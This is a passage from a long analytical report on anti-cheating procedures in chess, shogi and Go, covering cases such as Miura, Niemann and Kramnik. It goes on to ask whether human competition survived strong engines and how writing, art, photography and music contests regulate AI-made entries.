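The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) can increase or reduce a penalty. In a case about the Russian chess federation's breach of Ukrainian sovereignty, FIDE's appeal chamber rejected a suspension and fined the federation €45,000. ChessBase's *Court of Arbitration for Sport finds FIDE sanctions insufficient* reports that CAS then imposed further measures.

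National federations handle most cases from smaller tournaments. Their bans normally apply only in their own country, but a federation can ask FIDE to adopt one that lasts at least 12 months.

FIDE also has a fast-track procedure for minor violations and for cheating presumed from statistics. An edition of FIDE's *Procedural Rules of the Fair Play Commission* from about 2022 limits fast-track penalties to a ban of one, two or three months. A player can accept the ban or have a single member of the ethics commission decide the case. That edition describes the fast track as a procedure for violations other than cheating, so this limit may not apply to cases based on statistics.

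### "Comfortable satisfaction"

FIDE's judges must be comfortably satisfied that the accused is guilty, which is the standard of proof CAS applies in doping and corruption cases. This requires more than the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil lawsuits, but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. More serious charges require stronger evidence.

Sports lawyers do not normally attach a number to this standard. FIDE's range of 99% to 99.9% for chess is high for a standard meant to be less demanding than the criminal one. A high figure is sensible for statistical evidence, though, because a calculated probability accounts only for the errors included in the calculation, and not for problems such as an outdated rating or selectively chosen games. Judges cannot calculate a comparable figure for physical evidence, such as a phone found behind a toilet, so they have to decide for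 themselves how convincing it is.

### Who has to prove what

Normally, FIDE has to prove that a player cheated. But if the only evidence is a z-score above the threshold, FIDE presumes the player cheated, and the player has to rebut that presumption.

The main argument for the presumption is that online cheats leave little other evidence. An investigator cannot search a player's bedroom months after a game, and the player knows far more about what happened there. Doping rules similarly require an athlete with a banned substance in their body to explain it. A fixed threshold also stops judges with no statistical training from ignoring strong evidence in one case and accepting weaker evidence in the next.

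However, a z-score is only an estimate, while a positive doping test establishes a physical fact and the athlete can ask for a second sample to be tested. An honest player might answer a high z-score with preparation notes, camera recordings or recent results that their rating does not yet reflect, but may have none of these.

Players whose ratings are too low are most at risk. In the earlier example of an improving player judged on 800 positions, about 1 in 43 honest players would reach the online threshold. If 1% of such players cheat and every cheat reaches the threshold, only about 30% of those who reach it will be cheats. The presumption would then put the burden of proof on a group of mostly innocent players.

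The presumption also adds little in strong cases. If the odds of guilt really are 1,000 to 1, judges can be comfortably satisfied without it. It affects the verdict only when they would otherwise have doubts, which is when a mistake is most likely. A safer rule would require the player to respond once the score passes the threshold, but FIDE would still have to prove that the rating and the choice of games were sound.

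### Why accusing someone can be an offence

FIDE can punish a person who accuses a player of cheating, publicly or privately, without acceptable grounds for reasonable suspicion. During a competition, a player or captain may still report a suspicion privately to an official so that the official can watch the suspected person.

Accused players can lose invitations and sleep badly long before anyone rules on the accusation, and honest players usually cannot disprove it. Publicity can also ruin an investigation, because a real cheat who hears about it can get rid of the evidence. FIDE therefore requires everyone involved to keep a complaint confidential until the investigation ends.

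The test for an accusation is whether a reasonable person, given the evidence, would believe that cheating could have occurred. A complaint fails automatically if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. The usual penalty for an accusation that fails this test is a warning, but the commission can send severe or repeated cases to the ethics judges. Posting the accusation on social media can make a case severe.

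This rule could discourage people from reporting real cheats, because a witness rarely has proof. The exception for private reports reduces that risk, but only if officials act on the reports.

### Six accused players

The best-known cases from chess, shogi and Go involved very different kinds of evidence.

| Player | Main evidence | Decision | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Feller, chess, 2010 | Text messages between accomplices | FIDE ban of two years and nine months | A French court gave him a suspended prison sentence in 2019 |
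| Mihaela Sandu, chess, 2015 | Results above her rating | No finding against her | FIDE punished her accusers |
| Hiroyuki Miura, shogi, 2016 | Absences from the board; moves that resembled a program's | Suspension for the rest of the year | An inquiry cleared him, and the association apologised and paid compensation |
| Igors Rausis, chess, 2019 | A phone in a toilet; a written admission | Six-year ban and loss of his grandmaster title | No reversal |
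| Kim Eun-ji, Go, 2020 | Moves that resembled a program's; a confession | One-year ban | She returned and became one of the world's strongest women players |
| Hans Niemann, chess, 2022 | Admitted online cheating; nothing over the board | No penalty for over-the-board play | He sued, and the parties settled |

Feller played for France at the 2010 Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia. Cyril Marzolo followed his games online from France, ran an engine and sent its moves in coded text messages to Arnaud Hauchard, the team's coach. Hauchard then signalled the moves to Feller by standing at particular tables in the hall. Feller did not need a device, so searching him would have found nothing. A vice-president of the French federation discovered the scheme when she saw a message on a phone that Marzolo had been using. Feller denied cheating.

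Rausis was 58 and close to the world's top 50 when officials caught him cheating with a phone at a tournament in Strasbourg. His rating had risen for years at an age when most players decline, so FIDE's fair-play officials already suspected him and had a reason to watch him. The phone and his admission then proved that he had cheated. A photograph that appeared to show him using a phone in a toilet cubicle spread online. No sport should want evidence collected that way, even if the player turns out to be guilty.

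FIDE has continued to take away titles in such cases. Officials linked the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko to a phone hidden in a toilet at the 2024 Spanish team championship. On appeal, he received a ban until October 2026, with a further year suspended, and lost his grandmaster title, according to FIDE.

Kim was 13 when she beat a leading professional in an online game. Others noticed how closely her moves matched a program's, and she admitted to the Korean association that she had used one. Her confession mattered because a single game would have been weak statistical evidence. The one-year ban let her return to the game with nearly her whole career ahead of her.

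### Sandu and Miura: penalties before proof

Sandu, a Romanian player, was among the early leaders of the 2015 European women's championship in Georgia despite a modest rating. Rivals signed letters calling for action against her, including stopping the live broadcast of her games. Nobody found a device or an accomplice. She had to play the rest of the tournament among people who had publicly doubted her, and no later ruling could let her replay those games.

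In Case 3/2015, FIDE's ethics judges treated the accusers as the offenders. The heaviest penalty was a suspended three-month ban. The ruling established that judges should ask what a neutral and reasonable observer would have thought, even if the accusers were sincere.

Miura lost much more. He had qualified to challenge Akira Watanabe for the Ryuo title, the richest in shogi. Several professionals, including Watanabe, suspected him of consulting a program on his phone when he left the board. The Japan Shogi Association questioned him on 11 October 2016 and suspended him the next day, three days before the match began. Its official reason was that he had said he would request leave but had not submitted the request. Tadahisa Maruyama, whom Miura had beaten in the qualifying final, took his place.

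That December, an independent committee led by a former prosecutor-general found no evidence that Miura had cheated. Experts examined his devices for the committee, which also found that the rate at which his moves matched a program's was not unusual for a professional. Video of one game contradicted a claim that he had been away for about half an hour. The committee still thought the suspension had been unavoidable, given how soon the match was due to start and how much turmoil there would have been otherwise.

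This is hard to accept because the association could have searched Miura, locked up his phone and kept him away from any room where an accomplice might be. Those measures would have protected Watanabe whether Miura was guilty or innocent. The association's president resigned, and members later voted three directors out of office. Miura reached a settlement with the association in May 2017, but Watanabe had already beaten Maruyama, and nobody replayed the match.

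### Niemann: a record of cheating elsewhere

In September 2022, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to 19-year-old Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann admitted he had cheated online at ages 12 and 16. Carlsen then said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

Chess.com, which had closed Niemann's account, reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. The investigation found no evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game, according to Sport Resolutions.

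A record of online cheating makes it reasonable to watch a player more closely, but it does not show that he received moves in a particular game, or how he could have done so in a guarded hall. The St. Louis organisers handled this part of the affair better than the shogi association had, by delaying the broadcast, increasing the checks and letting Niemann finish the tournament.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to keep him out of professional chess. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August without a ruling on whether the cheating accusation was fair. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in their game and said he was willing to play Niemann again. Chess.com stood by its report but restored Niemann's account, almost a year after the game.

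FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but did not find him guilty of making an unfounded accusation. Its judges recognised that a person can have reasonable grounds for suspicion even if an investigation finds no cheating.

### Kramnik: accusations by statistics

Vladimir Kramnik, whom Topalov's team had accused in 2006, later became an accuser. From September 2023, he posted statistics about players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event for titled players, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024, he posted a list of twelve leading players under that name. He repeatedly questioned the play of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular streamer, and asked about an engine running on a second monitor. Kramnik said he was asking for investigations and had not accused anyone.

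Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Schulz recalls in *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE* that Naroditsky had talked in his final stream about the strain of the allegations. FIDE's management filed a complaint against Kramnik on 10 November, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. The commission mentioned Naroditsky's death for context and did not claim that Kramnik had caused it. The Czech grandmaster David Navara, another of the players concerned, told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts.

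The Fair Play Commission asked several experts, including Regan, to examine Kramnik's claims. They found that the long winning streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, another player Kramnik had questioned, were normal for someone of his strength. A player who is strong enough relative to their opponents to win 90% of their games, for example, has about a 1.5% chance of winning any particular 40 games in a row, so they can expect some streaks that long over thousands of games. Regan also found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

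On 3 July 2026, the ethics chamber found Kramnik guilty on eight of eleven charges. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) shows that the chamber's three members were unanimous on only two of the eight, cyberbullying and failing to act as a role model. A majority also found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. The majority held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results can amount to an accusation even if the writer never says that anyone cheated.

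The chamber did not decide whether Kramnik's statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. The majority could still find the accusations reckless, because an accuser needs acceptable grounds before going public. The judges also noted that operators of other detection systems do not use them to publish data about named individuals.

The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed about the cheating accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds because other top players had voiced similar concerns. His first argument is hard to apply to a list of names headed "Cheating Tuesdays", though it might cover a table of results published without comment. Other players' general complaints about online cheating are poor evidence against a particular person.

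One weakness in the majority's reasoning is that it criticised Kramnik for not using FIDE's confidential procedures, although FIDE does not have to monitor private online events such as Titled Tuesday. The chamber accepted that Kramnik had offered to work with FIDE and that nothing had come of it. A ban on public accusations is easier to defend if someone has a duty to answer complaints made privately, though none of this excuses naming players publicly.

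The judges also criticised how slowly FIDE had acted. The complaint concerned posts from as early as 2023, and the judges thought distress over Naroditsky's death had probably prompted it. Much of the evidence consisted of links to web pages, which can change or disappear. The chamber disregarded material that was too unreliable and said that parties must submit permanent copies.

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The chamber ruled that it could not combine a ban with a fine, and banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended for a three-year probation period. He must also do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. Kramnik replied that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess.

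Kramnik appealed the ban to CAS, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026) ("Date set for CAS hearing of Kramnik's appeal against FIDE decision"). He has also sued FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000. CAS could still overturn the ban or change its length.

### What a fair procedure needs

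Before anyone is accused, an organiser should write down what counts as evidence, who has to prove the case and how sure the judges must be. The shogi association had no general ban on phones during games when it suspended Miura, and did not introduce one until that December. It had to invent its response within days, under pressure from the players who suspected him.

The accused needs to see the specific evidence and have time to answer it. In a small contest, the hearing could be a video call with two or three people who did not make the complaint and are not competing for the prize. An expert who produced the statistical evidence should explain it but not vote on the verdict. Someone who was not on the original panel should hear any appeal, and the organiser should name that person in the rules.

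The case should stay confidential until it is decided, but the organiser may have to act sooner. Extra supervision, a delayed broadcast or a temporary hold on the prize money does little harm if the player turns out to be innocent. Removing someone from a final usually cannot be undone, so it requires much stronger evidence.

FIDE's procedure is weakest in how it treats the wrongly accused. FIDE can punish the accuser, but its fair-play regulations have no provision for compensating the victim, and each party pays its own costs in an investigation. Miura received money only after a scandal in which the association's leaders lost their posts. Most small contests could not afford a similar settlement, but they can still restore a result or prize, refund the person's costs and announce the finding to everyone who heard the accusation.

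## Whether human competition kept its players and audience

People who recommend chess as a model usually point to its popularity. Chess has many more rated and online players than in 1997, but much of the growth came more than 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Go has done worse, at least in Japan, where the number of players roughly halved between 2006 and 2021.

### Chess since Deep Blue

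| Measure | Early figure | Before the pandemic | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players on FIDE's standard rating list | 22,742 (January 1997) | 352,234 (about 2019) | 502,209 (2025) |
| US Chess members | 94,937 (January 2003) | 94,948 (February 2020) | 111,898 (June 2025) |
| Chess.com accounts | 1 million (2010) | 10 million (2014) | 252 million (March 2026) |

FIDE's rating list grew 22-fold, but Deep Blue's win made no visible difference to its growth. Old lists in the online archive OlimpBase show that it grew about 14% a year from January 1990 to January 1997 and about 13% a year over the next four years.

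FIDE also started rating much weaker players. The minimum rating used to be 2000 but had fallen to 1000 by July 2012, according to *FIDE Statistics Suggest That Chess Is On The Rise*. A club player rated 1400 could therefore join the list without being new to chess. This seems to have happened in England. The English Chess Federation's own grading list shrank slightly, from 12,814 players in the 2004–05 season to 12,381 seven seasons later, while the number of active English players with a FIDE rating rose from 615 to 985 (English Chess Federation, 2025).

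Inactive players also stay on FIDE's list. Migla, in *Rating analytics*, found that about half of the 352,234 players in the table, roughly 176,000, were active. A blogger's annual count, *FIDE Rating List* (2025), implies about 152,000 active players in January 2023 and 194,000 in January 2025. The full list grew by 38% in about five years, but the number of active players grew by only about 10%.

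US Chess lost 15% of its members in less than three years after raising its dues in 2003, and had regained almost none of them by 2008. In February 2020 it had just eleven more members than in January 2003. Membership collapsed when the pandemic stopped tournaments, then recovered and reached a record 117,716 in February 2024, according to US Chess' *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025).

According to *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025), the number of chess grandmasters rose from 524 in 1993 to at least 1,730, although only 700 to 1,000 of them are active. India had two grandmasters in 1993 and now has at least 75.

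The evidence on audiences and prize money is weaker. People watched 3.9 million hours of Chess.com's broadcasts in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Board Report*. The site averaged 9.7 million daily users, so this is about 24 minutes per daily user over three months. Views of the company's social media posts fell by 34% from a year earlier, partly because the company was moving its event coverage to another brand. There are no streaming figures from 1997 for comparison.

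Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 at the 2025 Esports World Cup, the first to include chess. This was probably new money for the game, but a single prize cannot show whether professionals in general earn more than they did before Deep Blue.

### What caused the growth

vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, names three causes of the recent boom: pandemic shutdowns, live streaming, and The Queen's Gambit, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy that came out in October 2020. All three are plausible, but they overlapped in time, so nobody can easily say how much each contributed.

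The pandemic gave people time to play chess online, but it also cut US Chess membership to about 52,000 by April 2021, a level last recorded in 1983 (US Chess, 2023).

It also cannot directly explain most of Chess.com's accounts. The site had 100 million in December 2022 and added another 150 million in a little over three years, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Most lockdowns were over by December 2022. The company credits part of the later growth to India, where participation boomed in 2024 as Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion in history. Some of the accounts must be abandoned or duplicates, since fewer than 4% are in use on an average day.

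Schools may explain much of the growth in US Chess membership. The federation sells discounted youth memberships to clubs and schools in blocks of vouchers. It issued 4,432 vouchers in the 2022–23 financial year and 19,643 in the next, an increase of about 15,000. Total membership rose by about 17,500 between February 2023 and February 2024. The two increases are only roughly comparable, because some vouchers go unused and some of the children would have joined anyway.

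The Strong credits computers with much of the popularity of chess. Chess could have had most of the benefits of computers even if engines had stopped improving in 1990, because a program can give a beginner a good game without being able to beat the world champion, and two people playing each other over the internet do not need an engine.

The rules on engines are unlikely to have caused the boom, because the main ones were in place long before it. Hardly anyone takes up a game because its federation bans phones. The rules probably did more to keep existing players, who might have left if they had expected to lose to opponents secretly using engines.

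There is no good way to measure this effect, because no comparable group of players had the same streaming, television series and pandemic without the rules. The nearest comparison is in correspondence chess, where Chess.com's daily championship, which bans engines, has attracted far more players than the ICCF's, which allows them. But Chess.com's event would probably draw many more players even if both had the same rule, because Chess.com can advertise to millions of users and few people have the patience to pursue the ICCF title.

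### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019. "AlphaGo influenced my decision to retire," he said on a television show in 2020 (Kim, *Lee Sedol*). He later explained that he had learned Go as an art. An MIT Technology Review piece quotes him as saying, "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (discussed following a forum post by smatovic, *Article*, 2026).

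Lee's retirement shows how the machines affected one great player's motivation, but it is weak evidence of how many other people stopped playing. A Japanese government survey provides better evidence by counting people who play Go and shogi, including on computers. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, published the figures in *日本棋院経営改革委員会中間報告概要* (2025) ("Summary of the management reform committee's interim report").

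| Game | 2006 | 2011 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go players in Japan | 2.05 million | 1.53 million | 1.40 million | 1.05 million |
| Shogi players in Japan | 4.42 million | 3.93 million | 3.63 million | 3.37 million |

Go lost a quarter of its players between 2006 and 2011, when programs were still far weaker than professionals. It lost another quarter between 2016 and 2021, a period that includes both AlphaGo's victories and the pandemic. AlphaGo may have contributed to the second fall, but Go had already been losing players before then. Shogi lost only about 7% of its players between 2016 and 2021, although a program beat its Meijin in the same month that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. If losing to machines drove people away, shogi should have lost more players than it did.

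The Nihon Ki-in's money problems are older still, with deficits in most of the past 30 years. Its committee partly blames the share of income that goes to professionals, which rose from 29% in the mid-1980s to more than half. Tournament revenue, which makes up about 60% of the association's income, has not fallen much, but the tournaments have become less profitable. If the deficits continue, the committee expects the association to have trouble keeping enough cash to operate safely.

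Professionals depend heavily on a few sponsors. The Mainichi newspaper sponsors the Honinbo, Japan's oldest Go title. The winner of the 70th edition received 32 million yen, according to the Nihon Ki-in. Players just below the top earn much less. The forum thread *Japanese pro earnings 2024* puts that year's seventh-highest earner at 13.4 million yen, about $90,000.

The Japanese figures do not represent Korea or China, where the top Go players are stronger and sponsors have tended not to stay long. Korean sponsors are still interested in matches against machines. In July 2026, a textbook publisher and a business newspaper sponsored a three-game match between Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, and the program KataGo (Jung [정], 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, "Ten years after AlphaGo, AI and humans meet again"). Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin [이], 2026, *이세돌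 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, "Ten years after Lee Sedol, even Shin Jin-seo cannot get past AI").

### How professionals' play changed

Go professionals have played better since AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the decision scored 97 out of 100.

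The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. New moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, but the gap then shrank to 0.09 points.

Lee's remark about the answer key suggests that players were simply memorising the program's moves, and the researchers tested this. When they removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the professionals' moves, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in their replies to opponents who departed from the program's best line. Memorisation may therefore explain some of the improvement, but not all of it.

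The researchers leave open whether the programs caused the improvement, because every professional had access to them at about the same time. Players can also improve without their contests becoming closer. Lee said in a 2026 lecture that the gap between the leading professionals and the rest has grown because the leaders make better use of AI, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) ("Lee Sedol on the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match").

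### The argument from chess to other contests

Supporters of the precedent argue that people still enter and watch human chess tournaments even though everyone knows engines play far better than any person, so they must value something other than the best possible moves. Supporters conclude that people probably value the same thing in other activities, so human contests there can survive too.

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford says chess became more popular after Kasparov's defeat, having first joked that people stopped playing and clubs folded. Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* extends the argument to art, reasoning that people like to see other humans do remarkable things and are less impressed when a machine does them.

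Chess shows that a human contest can survive a superior machine. It is much weaker evidence that human contests generally thrive afterwards, because people choose chess as their example after seeing it grow. Japanese Go suggests a gloomier outcome, but it isn't a random choice either.

Supporters often add that people still run races although cars are faster. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov agrees that the fears about chess did not come true, but he calls the comparison with cars "a spurious analogy" because computers have changed how well people play chess, while cars do not help people run faster. Cars also do not create a similar cheating problem, because a runner cannot secretly use one in a stadium. Writing and programming are closer to chess than to running in both respects.

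Sam Kahn, who played tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, is pessimistic about what computers have done to chess. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, he replies to his colleague Francisco Toro, who had argued that computers brought chess to new heights and that doctors and lawyers could benefit from AI in a similar way. Kahn accepts that the standard of play has risen but thinks the fun has gone. Players used to argue about a finished game while onlookers joined in. After a recent tournament game, his opponent entered the moves into an engine while they queued for a sandwich, and it listed the blunders in a draw they had both been proud of.

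A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* makes a similar point about Go programs, writing that their great strength makes them worse partners for playing and reviewing games, and that they cannot replace what players got from talking to each other. Membership figures would not show this loss, because someone who enjoys the game less may still play it. No competition rule could prevent it either, since players do the analysis after the game.

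Kahn also objects to the "sort of security state" that tournaments need to keep engines out, and fears that AI will do to art what it did to chess. He argues that people care more about whether art expresses someone's experience than about how excellent it is. This could help human art contests. If readers want to know what a person felt, a better-written story by a machine is no substitute. But they need to know which story a person wrote, and they may not be able to tell from the finished text.

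A more basic problem with the comparison is that chess players make moves in order to compete, while many other contests exist to choose a product or a person. Nobody needs the moves of a chess game once it is over, and if an engine supplied better ones, the spectators would lose what they came to see. A company that holds a competition for a new logo wants a good logo, and may be happy to get one from a machine. An employer that sets a programming test wants to know how well the candidate will do the job. If the job involves working with AI, an employer that tests candidates without it may choose the wrong person, however fair the test is.

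Some contests have two purposes that could lead to different rules on AI. A novel prize, for example, honours the writer and recommends a book to readers.

Even where human contests survive, the people who earn a living from them may no longer be able to. Chess has millions of players but at most about a thousand active grandmasters, many of whom were never going to get rich from tournaments. The popularity of amateur chess is therefore no reason to expect professional illustrators or translators to keep their incomes.

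### Five conditions for using the precedent

Chess rules are a useful guide to another contest to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. The contest tests a performance. The organiser wants to know what entrants can do themselves, and a better result from a machine would not serve the same purpose.
2. Officials can observe the performance, or at least enough of it to notice outside help.
3. Officials can measure outside help, and know how often their method flags honest entrants and how often it misses cheats.
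4. One body controls the titles and penalties, so that a cheat cannot avoid a ban by entering the next event.
5. The audience cares that a human did it. The audience here includes the sponsors and the other entrants.

Testing a performance is different from having an audience that cares about it. A recruitment test, for example, may measure a performance that nobody wants to watch. People may also care about human work when they are choosing a product, as buyers of handmade pottery often do. If the audience does not care, the organiser will struggle to find anyone willing to pay for supervision or put up with searches.

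Chess still seems to have an audience for human competition. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that Chess.com users played 23 million games against other people on 17 February 2026, although the site also offers computer opponents at every level. This shows high demand for human opponents, but not whether people prefer them to computers, because the count leaves out games against the computer.

Observation and measurement can partly replace each other, as they do in over-the-board and online chess. An organiser who can do neither has to trust the entrants or allow computer help. The ICCF allowed it, and as a result nearly all its games are now draws.

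Chess meets some of the conditions only partly. Nobody knows how many cheats FIDE's statistical test misses, and Chess.com and FIDE impose their penalties separately. But FIDE can keep a banned player out of nearly all serious over-the-board chess and take away a grandmaster title that took years to earn. Someone who has no title to lose and can enter a different competition under a new name the following week has much less reason to fear being caught.

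## Applying the precedent to writing, art, photography and music contests

Writers, artists, photographers and composers usually work alone and send in a finished piece, so organisers can't search them while they work or delay a broadcast, as chess organisers can. Organisers still have to decide, as in chess, whether AI work may enter, what help human entrants may use, and what to do when somebody says a winner broke the rules.

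### Whether AI work may enter

The Colorado State Fair had no rule on AI in 2022, when Jason Allen won $300 and first prize for digital art by emerging artists. The category covered any artistic practice using digital technology. Allen had made his picture with Midjourney, a program that produces images from written descriptions, and entered it under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The judges later said they had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but would have given him the prize anyway. Since judges may not recognise a product's name, organisers should ask in plain words on the entry form which parts of the work AI made.

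The following year, the German artist Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI image that looked like an old photograph of two women. He refused the prize, saying he had entered to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI before they announced the result, and that the category welcomed experimental methods. As with Hitech's first win in Pennsylvania, people argued about something the rules could have settled beforehand.

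Some organisers have since banned AI work. World Press Photo, which runs a leading contest for news photography, announced in 2023 that photographs in its three main categories had to be taken with a lens-based camera. It banned synthetic images and generative fill, which invents part of a picture, but allowed some AI enhancement tools. It wanted people to be able to trust the winning pictures. A news photograph has to show something that happened, so this ban would make sense even if nobody cared how skilled the photographer was.

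The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, adopted a more limited rule in 2023. A work with no human authorship is ineligible, but a work that uses AI can compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. If a person writes a song and a machine sings it, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not a vocal one. Other contests with several prizes could copy this rule, because it makes the organiser say which human performance each prize is for.

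Australia banned AI-made music from its top charts in August 2026 to protect "the human nature of artistry", according to AFP's *Australia's top music charts ban AI songs* (2026). Charts measure what people buy and play, so the ban only matters if AI songs would otherwise be popular enough to appear. People who listen to those songs may not know they are AI-made, or may not mind. The ban is therefore better evidence that the industry values human work than that listeners do.

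A separate category lets AI work compete without taking a prize from human entrants. In *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026), a Beijing photographer named Xia recommended such categories and said that some international photography contests already had them. Chess engines have had their own events since 1970, and nobody has needed to check those events for hidden human players, who would now lose every game. In art, however, human work can still win an AI category. In 2024, the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo that appeared to have no head in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. The judges gave it third place and it won the public vote, but the organisers disqualified it when he told them it was a real photograph. An AI category therefore needs proof of how the work was made as much as a human one does.

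Organisers can also admit AI work if entrants declare it. The Pitcher Festival, an advertising event, lets teams in its 2026 young people's competition submit video made entirely with AI, provided that they disclose it and that the idea, strategy and creative direction are their own. This suits advertising, where a client wants a good campaign and will expect the team to use such tools. In April 2025, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences adopted a similar approach for the Oscars. It said in its rules that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It also told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work, which they can only do if they know what the filmmakers used AI for.

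Whichever option they choose, organisers face a problem of volume that chess never had. A computer in a chess tournament took one place and played one game at a time, while one person with a language model can write hundreds of stories in a day. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries, according to Lit Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI*, and people have to read them all. Limiting each person to one entry helps, as does charging an entry fee, though a fee also excludes writers who can't afford it.

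### Which help a writer may use

The Caine Prize awards £10,000 each year for a short story by an African writer. Publishers enter the stories, which must be 3,000 to 10,000 words long and already published in print or online, according to Caine Prize's *Enter the Prize*. After a dispute over its 2026 winner, the prize wrote an AI policy for 2027. It now requires an AI declaration for every story submitted and another from each shortlisted writer, according to Caine Prize's *Press*.

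The Caine Prize's policy for 2027 entries allows spelling and grammar tools. It excludes text that an AI wrote, even if the writer then edited or rewrote it, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. The entry criteria listed in Opportunities For Africans' *The Caine Prize Award 2027 for African Writing (£10,000 Cash Prize)* (2026) also exclude stories translated with AI.

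The prize bans AI translation but accepts stories translated by people, and if one wins, the translator receives 30% of the money. The organizers evidently consider the English sentences a substantial part of what they reward, even though the translator did not invent the story. If a machine translated the story, no person would have written those sentences.

AI help with text a writer has already written is harder to classify, because it ranges from correcting a comma to rewriting a page, and organisers disagree about it. Realm Makers' *Generative AI Policy for The Realm Awards and The Aurora Contest* allows checkers that flag errors for the author to correct. BookLife, which reviews books and runs a prize, lets AI refine text that a person wrote. The London School of Economics (LSE) falls between these two. Its 2026 essay competition for master's students lets entrants use AI to fix spelling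 and grammar and to draft an outline, but not to improve the content.

| Contest | Help it allows | Help it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Caine Prize, 2027 | Spelling and grammar tools; human translators | AI text, even if rewritten; AI translation |
| Realm Awards | Checkers that flag errors; AI for research and brainstorming | AI text, even if edited by hand |
| LSE essay competition | AI for spelling, grammar and outlines | AI text; AI changes to the content |
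| BookLife | AI for research, copyediting and refining human text | Most material that originated with AI |

Some contests are stricter than any of these. The Bath Novel Award's *Prize terms and submissions information* excludes anything "originated, written or edited by artificial intelligence". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bars entrants to its story contest from using language models even to revise or summarise.

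A total ban on AI is simple, but writers can easily break it by accident because ordinary word processors now offer AI suggestions. An honest writer who accepts one is much like the chess player who forgot about the earbuds in her jacket. A sensible organiser would ask the writer to undo the change, if there is still time, and disqualify only people who concealed something important.

The Realm Awards rule is probably the easiest for an honest writer to follow. The tool may point out a mistake, but the writer must fix it. This distinction wouldn't help in chess, where knowing that a position contains a winning move can decide the game. In a story, knowing that a sentence has a grammatical error adds very little to the plot, the characters or the style.

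BookLife's rule is more generous but harder to enforce. A writer could ask an AI to refine their rough paragraph and get back one with few of the original words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) finds the same problem with peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. An organiser who permits polishing may be unable to tell from the finished text whether an AI polished it or wrote it.

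Vague rules also make admissions hard to judge. In November 2026, Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, and admitted the next day that he had used AI, according to a headline in Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026). "Using AI" can mean anything from checking a date to generating a chapter. Unless a prize's organizers have said which uses are acceptable, writers and the public can't tell whether such an admission matters.

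### The case for AI as a tool

Some people think these prizes protect the wrong thing. Aromolaran (2026) argues in *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?* that the African literary world has yet to rethink old assumptions about authenticity.

A good argument for this view is that literary prizes already allow novelists to have help. Editors cut chapters and suggest endings, and friends read drafts, but only the author's name goes on the cover. Established writers in London or New York can get this help more easily than a beginner in a country with few publishers. AI gives some of it to everyone at little cost, including people writing in their second or third language. If a contest bans AI editing, richer writers can still use human editors.

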